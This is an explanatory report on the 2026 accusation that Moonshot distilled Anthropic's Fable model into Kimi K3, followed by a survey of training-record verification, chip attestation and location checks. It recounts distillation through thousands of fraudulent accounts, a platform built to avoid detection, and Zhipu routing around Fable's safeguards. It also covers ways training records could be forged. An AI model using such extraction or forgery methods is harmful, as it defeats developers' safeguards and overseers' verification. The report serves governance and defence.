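Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company conceded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations, close behind Fable at 60 and Sol at 59. The next best open model scored 51.

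The accusations began the following week, on 21 July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. Kratsios made the specific charge about Fable the next day. He added that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that could switch between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to Quartz (2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, then called the alleged distillation "a heist", and Bessent said he was considering sanctions. When several officials repeat a charge, they add no evidence unless they have separate sources for it. That week OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

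On 23 July Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", Shen reported. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own innovations, according to Just Security. On 27 July the company released K3's weights and a technical report, and China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American threats the same day.

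In September the three US security agencies repeated the charge about Fable in their advisory, and OpenAI linked a separate extraction campaign to Moonshot. Anthropic published its own account that month, which differs from the government's on Fable.

### What the 15 days rule out

Xian counted from the day Anthropic restored Fable, which leaves out the three to four days the model was available after its first release in June. With those days included, Moonshot could have queried Fable for 18 or 19 days before K3's launch. (Xian dates the launch a day earlier than Moonshot does, perhaps because of time zones.) The June days matter more than their number suggests, because Moonshot could have used any replies it collected then at any point in the following five weeks.

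The timing rules out pre-training K3 on Fable's outputs. Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If Moonshot had kept up that pace for 19 days, at an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange, it would have collected 57 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the text it used to pre-train Kimi K2. Moonshot also wrote that, late in development, an early version of K3 handled most of the team's kernel optimisation (speeding up the core routines that run on the chips), which it could only have done after pre-training.

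The exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot could have supplied enough data for fine-tuning. Anthropic counts 23 million of them between May and July, an average of 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 1.5 million replies in six days, as many examples as DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. The replies would have cost about $75,000 at $50 per million output tokens, the price Fortune reported for Fable.

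The training itself doesn't have to take long either. DeepSeek's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for V3 took about 5,000 chip hours, or two and a half hours on its cluster. K3 is a bigger model and Moonshot probably used far more computing power for this stage, but a developer with enough chips could still do it in days.

The agencies alleged this kind of use, writing that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model" for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Caixin Global. With his joke, Xian therefore rebutted a claim that the government did not make. His dates do limit how much Fable could have contributed, because Moonshot had already built most of K3 by July.

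### Fable or an older Claude

The timing argument does not count against the claim that K3 learned from older Claude models, which Moonshot could have queried for months. According to CyberScoop, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models for K2 and K3 in a campaign that began by mid-2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports this broader claim. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, the vast majority of them to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic said that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, extracted Claude's reasoning from them and used it for training.

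The total of 23 million exchanges is nearly seven times what Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February. But some may have been used only to serve customers, and those from late July came after K3's launch. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used the reasoning to train "its models" but did not name K3, and it published no records that would let outsiders check what Moonshot did with the replies. It also said its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gave no figures.

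Anthropic's account gives much less support to the charge about Fable. Anthropic says only one of the misuse cases it described, a distillation case, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt to distill Fable that it recounts was by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Zhipu wanted Fable's hacking skills, found that the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. On a plain reading, the Moonshot case did not involve Fable.

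This is the best public evidence against Kratsios's charge, because Anthropic has the logs and has campaigned for action against distillation. If it had caught Moonshot copying its best public model, it would have had good reason to say so. It might have kept quiet to protect the reputation of Fable's safeguards, but it was willing to report Zhipu's attempt.

Both claims could still be true. The agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks. Moonshot might also have bought Fable's replies from a reseller, in which case Anthropic's logs would show only the reseller's accounts. Anthropic says Chinese developers buy such transcripts and names SenseTime as a buyer.

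A third possibility is that the government misread ordinary testing. In its launch post, Moonshot compared K3 with Fable on kernel optimisation tasks that gave each model up to 24 hours, and it said a third party had run Fable. So someone was querying Fable at length for Moonshot's benefit, and they could do that without anyone training on the replies. The label "Fable data" is also imprecise, because when Fable's safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead.

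Fable is a Claude model, so the claim that K3 learned from Fable can't be more probable than the claim that it learned from some Claude model. On the public evidence, it is considerably less probable.

### What outsiders can test

Moonshot's alleged relaying makes the easiest tests unreliable, because answers from Moonshot's own service that sound like Claude may have been written by Claude. To study K3 itself, a tester has to run the released weights on a machine that Moonshot does not control. An analyst said in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that K3 needs Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems to run well, at $4 million to $6 million per rack. A tester could rent them instead of buying them.

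The technical report is less useful. Moonshot's summary of *Kimi K3* describes generating large numbers of tasks to train the model in reasoning, coding and using software tools. A developer would be most likely to use a rival's model at this stage, but the summary does not name the models that wrote the tasks.

A planted signal such as a watermark can provide strong evidence, but Bessent's remark about watermarks can hardly refer to the text watermark that Anthropic has announced for Claude. Anthropic announced it on 11 August, almost four weeks after K3's launch, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. Bessent may have meant another company's watermark or used the word loosely for any resemblance. In the remarks that MeriTalk quoted, he named no models and described no test. Anthropic's watermark could help in future disputes, since the company is also adding it to models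 it released before August.

Comparing weights would not help here, because the alleged method is distillation. A tester could instead use the method of Rawat and colleagues, with one of Moonshot's earlier open models as the reference and Fable, Opus and GPT as the candidate teachers. But the method needs the teacher's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides. Fable and Opus also come from the same developer and may write alike, so telling them apart is probably harder than telling Claude from GPT.

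Nobody appears to have published a test of K3's weights for traces of a teacher model. Moonshot released the weights five days after Kratsios's accusation, when a guilty company might have held them back. This is only weak evidence of innocence, because Moonshot had already promised the release and may have known how little outsiders could learn from the weights.

### The GB300 servers and Thailand

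Kratsios said that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell line of chips, and Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported the conduct as a breach of US export rules.

The purchase, if it happened, probably violated US rules. It is less clear whether the use in Thailand did, because "accessed" could mean that Moonshot rented time on someone else's machines, which the rules generally permitted.

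Owning GB300s would not prove that Moonshot trained K3 on them. K3 runs best on such systems, so Moonshot could have wanted them to serve customers. Nor does K3's size imply that Moonshot needed them. K3 uses an estimated 50 billion parameters per token, and if Moonshot trained it on as much text as K2, pre-training would have taken:

6 × 50 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 1.4 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. At V3's efficiency, DeepSeek's 2,048 older H800s could have done it in about 11 weeks. The amount of text is a guess, because Moonshot has not disclosed it.

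Moonshot's publications mention tests on several chips, including Nvidia's H20 and H200, but these tests concern software speed, not K3's training run. Researchers could search K3's weights for traces of the chips used to train it, as DePue did with DeepSeek's models. A match with Blackwell would support Kratsios's claim about training but not his claim about Thailand. It would also have no bearing on whether K3 learned from Fable, because Moonshot could have used restricted chips without distilling anybody's model, or distilled a model without using restricted chips.

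### China's reply and counter-accusation

The Commerce Ministry said that the American charges lacked evidence and legal backing, and that Washington was ignoring the "extremely short interval" between the releases of the American and Chinese models. In CSET's translation, the ministry also argued that some Chinese models already led the world. Xian also made the argument about the short interval, and it has the same limits here. The second argument is weak because a model can learn from a rival and still beat it on some tests.

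The ministry then claimed that "many U.S. AI companies have distilled from China's models". It named no company and offered no evidence, so this claim is no better verified than Kratsios's "we have information".

Some public evidence supports this. Besides Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5, Fortune reported that Cursor, an American coding company, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, although Cursor may have started from Kimi's weights rather than distilling the model. These examples involve open models that anyone may download, subject to the licence. They weaken the claim that distillation is theft in itself, but they don't show whether Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to copy a closed model.

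The ministry also cited American companies that opposed the threatened sanctions. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta and Microsoft, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised extraction. The signatories favoured targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction, so their letter does not endorse Moonshot's denial.

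### The best case for each side

An American official could make the following case that K3 learned from Fable. Moonshot had been collecting Claude's replies for a year and had thousands of accounts in place when Fable came out. MiniMax had already switched a similar operation to a new Claude model within a day. Moonshot had 18 or 19 days to query Fable, and the last stage of training would gain most from the replies. Its denial covers all other companies' models, so Anthropic's findings contradict it even if Fable played no part. Moonshot also hid the relaying from its own customers, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt its other statements.

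A defender of Moonshot could reply that the government has published no evidence for its specific charge, and that Anthropic's detailed account points to Opus. K3's progress could instead have come from its design changes, which Moonshot says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Moonshot had already published two of those changes as papers with code. The agencies' advisory also contains mistakes in its lists of source models, including the list for Moonshot, which is a reason not to rely on its mention of Fable.

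K3's training data more likely than not included Claude's replies. The claim that those replies came from Fable is unverified, and Anthropic's account is a reason to doubt it.

### What would settle it

On the accuser's side, Anthropic could come closest to settling the question. It could test whether K3 assigns higher probability to the Fable replies that Anthropic sent to accounts it links to Moonshot than to new Fable replies to the same prompts. Repeating the test with Opus's replies would show which model K3 learned from. To address suspicions of cherry-picking, Anthropic could choose the prompts in advance and let a neutral examiner see the logs in private.

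A clear positive result would be very hard to explain away, but a negative one would not clear Moonshot, because the company might have bought other replies or rewritten the replies before training. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude to clean up captured reasoning in this way.

Moonshot could answer with a version of K3 saved before 9 June, which could not have learned from Fable. If that version already scored nearly as well as the released model, Fable's contribution must have been small, whatever the later training data contained. Moonshot would have to prove the date, for example with a hash published at the time. To support its wider denial about Claude, it would have to open all its fine-tuning data to a verifier, including data from long before June.

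The government could give a neutral body or an allied government the dates, accounts and access routes behind its claim about Fable. The Thai data centre's rental contracts and job records would show who used the GB300 chips and when, and serial numbers could trace the servers that Moonshot allegedly bought.

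## Proving a training run from its records

To support its denial, Moonshot could give a verifier the full record of K3's training, known as a training transcript. It would contain the training data in the order it was used, the code, the settings, the random seeds, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier would then test whether training on this data produces these weights.

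Researchers have worked on such checks since 2021, but their largest published test covers a model with 2 billion parameters, and K3 has 1,400 times as many.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

The idea began with disputes over model ownership. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that a developer keep a log of checkpoints, settings and the data used at each step, so that it could prove it had trained a model that somebody else claimed. A verifier can start from any checkpoint, repeat the logged steps and see whether they lead to the next checkpoint. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a training history, and Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computing as training forwards.

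Other researchers soon found ways to forge these logs with less computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both forgery and the computation needed to check large models as unsolved problems.

Making forgery expensive is also not enough in a dispute over provenance, because a developer that has already paid for a training run might willingly pay more to hide a forbidden data source. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. The developer must be unable, even with a great deal of computing power, to find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights if honestly trained on. The paper offers tests that work towards this goal, without a mathematical guarantee.

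### How the developer makes the record

Before training, the developer computes a hash of every file in its dataset and combines the hashes into one. Changing a single character in any file would change the combined hash. If the developer combines the hashes in a tree structure called a Merkle tree, it can later reveal one file and prove that the file was in the dataset without revealing the rest.

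The developer then derives its random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, from the data itself. Choi and colleagues calculate the seed as:

seed = hash(hash of item 1, hash of item 2, …, hash of last item, a number the developer picks)

Tying the random seed to the training data prevents some simple forgeries. Without a fixed seed, a cheat could present the finished weights as the "random" starting point, or arrange the data so that training drifts towards weights they already have. Once the two are tied, swapping even one file gives different starting weights and a completely different data order.

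During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to a hash of each one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger of this kind and notes that the hashes show whether anyone has altered the records since, but not whether the training happened as recorded.

To test that, the verifier re-runs some segments, the stretches of training between two checkpoints. The developer must not know in advance which segments will be chosen. In *SciCheck* (2026), the random numbers that select the segments become public only after the developer has committed to its hashes.

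### Testing the model's memory

Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test that uses a model's better memory of recent training data. They measure this memory as:

memorisation = average penalty on text held out of training − penalty on the training text

If the penalty is 3.20 on held-out text and 3.15 on a segment's data, the memorisation is 0.05. In a genuine record, memorisation of a segment's data should be highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. A checkpoint the developer made up will usually lack this peak.

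Their main experiments used GPT-2, an old OpenAI design with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also found the memory effect in open Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The effect seemed to weaken near the end of training. Testing 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original run, not counting any re-run segments.

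The researchers then forged records in several ways. When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join and the model had no memory of the earlier data. When they blended two checkpoints to create false ones in between, the memory pattern disappeared. The test could also detect when they had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment.

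The memory test failed in the case that matters most for distillation, where the developer trains on extra data without declaring it. Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code, or 50% more web text, to one segment. The test missed both additions because a verifier cannot test for text it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would probably escape detection.

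### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *k* segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the segments are false, re-running 50 at random gives the verifier a 92% chance of catching at least one. If 1% are false, 50 re-runs give only a 39% chance, and the verifier needs about 300 for a 95% chance. The number of re-runs needed hardly depends on the length of the run. If DeepSeek had divided V3's training into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them would cost about $167,000, or 3% of the original training cost.

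Keeping the record would also require storage. One copy of V3's weights takes about 1.3 terabytes in a 16-bit format, so 10,000 checkpoints would take 13 petabytes. To reduce this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer save fewer checkpoints. When the verifier picks a segment, the developer would repeat it on its own machines and save more closely spaced checkpoints for the verifier to sample.

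The formula gives poor odds of detection when the false part is very small, as it would be with distillation. V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only about 0.2% of its chip hours. If the verifier spread 300 re-runs evenly over the whole run, it would have about a 42% chance of examining that stage, so it should sample each stage separately. At DeepSeek's prices, it could repeat everything after pre-training for about $10,000.

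Liu and Sharma's software (*Training Witnesses*, 2026) records every training step and replays a random 1% of them during the run. If DeepSeek had secretly trained on the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it, at 1,000 tokens each, they would have filled about 300 batches of the size Choi and colleagues used. The software would have had about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of replaying at least one of those batches.

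Saving the full weights at every step would be far too slow. Liu and Sharma instead multiply the weights by a fixed matrix to produce a small fingerprint, and record the fingerprint's hash before and after each step. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, which makes it hard to hide unrecorded training between them. They tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory on the largest model, and it caught nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of data that were big enough to matter. It detected added data far more reliably than the memory test did.

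The weak point is the program that signs the record, which runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot extract or alter the program's disguised code. They built it for academic researchers comparing results, where that assumption is reasonable, but a government would be unwise to assume the same of a well-funded company in a rival country.

### Why honest runs differ

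A verifier who re-runs an honest segment will usually get slightly different weights, because the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The order can depend on the chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is handling together, according to *DiFR* (2025). *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

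The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. *SciCheck* measures the error of a re-run relative to how far the weights moved:

error = distance between re-run and recorded end weights / distance the weights moved in the re-run

The verifier first re-runs segments of a training run it did itself, so it knows they are genuine. If the largest error in these re-runs is 0.5%, it might multiply this by a safety margin of 4 and reject any segment with an error of 2% or more.

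A wide tolerance leaves room for cheating, and a narrow one leads to false accusations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that longer segments make the choice harder because rounding differences build up. When the paper checked models' answers by recomputing them, the errors in a common 16-bit number format were large enough for an attacker to hide inside the tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can lie within the same tolerance, so more than one training history could pass.

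Developers can remove the differences by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Once runs repeat exactly, any mismatch means that something is wrong. Two parties who get different results can compare their checkpoints halfway through, then halfway through the half where they diverged, and so on. In an 18,000-step run, this would find the first disputed step in about 15 comparisons, and a referee would need to repeat only that step.

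Repeating a computation exactly requires the right hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists the type of chip among the things a developer must record so that others can reproduce a model's answers exactly, and suggests using rounding differences to identify the hardware. The records that clear a Chinese developer of distillation could therefore also reveal that it trained on restricted Nvidia chips. That may give even a developer that never used Claude a reason to refuse to share them.

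### Forged and incomplete records

The table shows the main ways in which a record could mislead a verifier, and what would help.

| Problem | Check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Invented checkpoints | Memory test and re-running random segments | A few false segments in a long run |
| Undeclared data in a recorded run | Re-running segments, or replaying steps during training | Small additions within the tolerance |
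| Declared data left out | Memory test, then re-running | Very small omissions |
| A starting point taken from another model | Seed derived from the data | A model fine-tuned from an earlier one that has no record |
| More training after the last checkpoint | Comparing the released weights with the last recorded ones | A closed model, whose weights outsiders cannot see |
| A separate run that the developer left out | Compute accounting and monitoring of the data centre | Runs on chips nobody has declared |

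The last problem is that a developer could do part of the work outside the transcript. It could train a helper model on Claude's answers at another site, then use the helper to write training data for its main model, and the main model's transcript could still be entirely accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable into a data centre to hash all the traffic. An auditor could then demand the original data behind any hash, which would make it harder for the developer to leave out files that arrived from elsewhere.

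The checks work best when the developer prepares for them before training. Nobody could now apply the whole procedure to K3 unless Moonshot happened to derive its seeds from its data. Moonshot could still hand over its checkpoints so that a verifier could re-run training from them, and a consistent record would be good evidence. But the verifier would have to consider that the company had months to prepare that record.

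### Can a transcript show that a source is absent?

A transcript that passes every check supports a claim such as "this model learned from these files and no others", but it does not show who wrote the files.

With Liu and Sharma's record, a verifier can easily check whether an exact piece of text was in the training data. Anthropic could submit the replies it sent to suspicious accounts, and a match would be hard to explain away. Finding no match would rule out only those exact words, not rewritten versions.

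A developer could also prove something about the general character of its data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags less than a certain share of the files. A detector for Claude's watermark could serve as the classifier if Anthropic shared the key, but rewriting text weakens watermarks too.

Training records may not reveal who produced purchased data. A developer may buy worked solutions from a company that says its staff wrote them, when in fact Claude did. The transcript would correctly identify the purchased file, and the developer might honestly believe the label. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes tying proofs of training to a committed list of data sources, calls verification "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". Such a proof can show that a model learned only from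 what is on the list, but not that the list is accurate.

A stricter verifier could ask for evidence of where each item came from. For synthetic text, the developer would record which model wrote it, the prompt and the random seed. DeepSeek says an internal version of R1 generated V3's reasoning examples. If DeepSeek kept that version, a verifier could run it on a random sample of the prompts and see whether it produces the same text. Claude answers relabelled as R1's would almost certainly fail this test. If 1% of the examples had false labels, checking 300 random examples would find at least one about 95% of the time, by the same formula as for segments.

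The verifier would also have to read the prompts, because a developer could paste a Claude answer into a prompt and ask its own model to rephrase it. The output would then be reproducible, but the Claude answer would be visible in the prompt. Each prompt may come from another model or a supplier, so the verifier may have to trace it back through many earlier sources. Nobody can recompute text that people wrote, so for that text the verifier has to rely on ordinary evidence such as contracts, payments to annotators and archived web pages, much of which a determined supplier could fake.

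Reinforcement learning is the biggest gap in the published methods. The model generates its own training data during training, so the developer cannot commit to the data beforehand, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. The American agencies allege that Moonshot used Fable's outputs at this stage. A developer could still log every answer and reward, and a verifier could re-run a sample of the judging. If Claude had secretly done the judging, the model named in the log should often give different scores.

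### Keeping the records private

In the version that Choi and colleagues tested, the developer shows the verifier its data, weights and code, so a competitor or a foreign government could not be the verifier. The simplest alternative is to use a third party that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a mutually trusted data centre. The developer would send its transcript there, and the verifier would re-run parts of it on site.

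The United States and China would struggle to agree on whose chips to put in such a data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online, suggests putting an audit room with no outside connection inside the developer's facility. Each side brings its own computer, both computers repeat the same randomly chosen work, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match. The draft warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, a hardware fault or a software error. Without an agreed way to find out which, false alarms could destroy the agreement.

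Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that recomputes work done on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses network monitoring devices and the DiFR method, which was designed for inference (running a finished model). Amodo also wants to make it possible to check claims about training on agreed code and data, and in June 2026 it published a note on algorithms for verifying both training and inference. In a discussion under *A system overview*, one participant recommended starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

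Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs a program in isolation and issues a signed statement of what it is running. In *ExclaveFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) point out that this statement usually covers the program at start-up but not the data it later processes. They also note that attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, which could let them sign false statements.

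Guo and colleagues therefore sign a record of every step that links the hashes of the input, the program and the output. Their design does not depend on hiding anything from the machine's owner, so it would suit a developer proving its own training run, who already knows the data. They built the system for groups of organisations that train a model together. It reduced training speed by less than 12%, but they measured a version with slightly weaker security because the full design needs changes to the chip maker's firmware.

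### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing about the private data involved. In principle, Moonshot could publish a proof that K3 came from a committed set of files, and anybody could check it without seeing the files.

The main obstacle has been the computation needed to produce a proof. *Verde* (2025) estimates that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work being proved, and that proving one training step of a small model takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take more than six months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as training. Based on DeepSeek's figure for the cost of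 training V3, a proof for that model would cost $2.8 trillion.

Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove, particularly with LoRA, because few weights change. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one such fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes ways to combine the proofs of many steps into a single certificate. It also describes a kind of proof that takes much less computation and shows that a model reaches a claimed score on questions an auditor chooses. Such a proof would not show which data the model learned from.

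Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the huge estimates apply only to the usual approach of proving every operation. In their design, the developer commits to hashes of intermediate results during training. When an auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on ordinary chips and proves only that a random sample of the numbers is correct. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the sampling formula gives a sample of 4,605 about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing them all.

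The paper estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Both figures are projections, and the paper lists thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving, at a useful scale, the calculations that adjust the weights.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could also reveal less than earlier ones, because it would give the auditor only a hash of the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal the procedure itself, which is often a trade secret.

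The first version would cover only pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It would exclude DeepSeek-V3, K3 and any reinforcement learning, so it could not settle a dispute like the one over K3 even if the prototype were finished on schedule.

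## Attested chips and compute accounting

A training transcript comes from the developer's own machines, so a determined developer could tamper with the program that signs it. The transcript also leaves out any work the developer did on other chips. Evidence from the chips could help with both problems. Some processors can already sign a statement about the software they run, and Congress is close to requiring a way to track exported AI chips.

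### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The procedure has five steps:

1. The maker builds a unique private key into each chip. It issues a certificate for the matching public key and signs the certificate with its own master key, called the root key.
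2. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of its software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip puts the number and the measurements into a report and signs it with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, the certificate against the maker's root key, and the measurements against a list of approved software.

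Without the random number, the prover could save a good report, change the software and send the old report again.

Suppose Moonshot let a verifier attest the GB300 servers it allegedly used in Thailand. A valid report would show that a genuine Nvidia chip had started with software Nvidia recognised. The server's main processor can issue a similar report on the program that launches the training.

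Engineers developed these features mainly for cloud computing, where a customer wants proof that the data centre's operator cannot read the customer's data. In a provenance dispute, the operator may be the party under suspicion, and it can have unsupervised physical access to the hardware for months.

An attestation report identifies code but not the source of the training data. An agreed program could hash every file it reads, and the chip could sign the hashes. Like a training transcript, this would show which files were used but not who wrote them. The verifier also would not know what the same chip had done earlier or what other chips were doing.

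The technology also has trouble with large jobs. In April 2025, the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). Even on a chip with trustworthy system software, researchers lack a reliable way to tell which training code is running if the developer tries to disguise it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this among the main unsolved problems.

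### Locating a chip by signal delay

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A trusted server, called a landmark, can therefore send a chip a random number, time the signed reply and calculate how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

If a chip's reply takes 1 millisecond, the chip is within about 100 kilometres. It is usually much closer than that, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cheat can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The only way to exceed the 100-kilometre limit is to use a radio or laser link through the air, which would let a chip 150 kilometres away reply in 1 millisecond.

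If a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur and a landmark there gets a reply from them in 1.2 milliseconds, the chips are within about 120 kilometres of the landmark. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds over fibre. The check is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark there could come from either country, and the verifier would need a second landmark to help tell which.

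*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, judges this method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. An unsigned memo with the same title puts the median error below 100 kilometres, citing a 2022 study by Kohls and colleagues. The median doesn't show how large the worst errors are, and those matter most when a chip may have been smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide and that a firmware update would be enough to add the feature to a chip.

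Three CSET researchers compared delay checks with other ways of tracking chips, and one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, described the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers judged only delay checks and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. GPS, inspections by video or mail, and software that tracks inventory were not secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. Feldgoise still said that delay checks had serious limitations and that inspections would be a useful supplement.

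The check locates only the chip's key, so someone who extracts the key can leave it in Malaysia on a cheap device that answers the landmark while the chip works in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. If one chip in 1,000 wrongly failed to match each month, 500,000 exported chips would produce 500 false alarms a month.

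Even a correct location may also say little about who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A delay check on the GB300s in Thailand could confirm where they were, but not that Moonshot was using them.

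### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want location checks mainly to catch smugglers. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

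Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Other evidence supports Foster's view that tracking is feasible. Two sources said that Alphabet tracks its own Tensor chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that backs the bill, points to prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

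*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress and a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose on-site audits, delay checks, or "attestations", in which a trusted company certifies that it still has all its chips. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The rules would not cover chips inside the United States.

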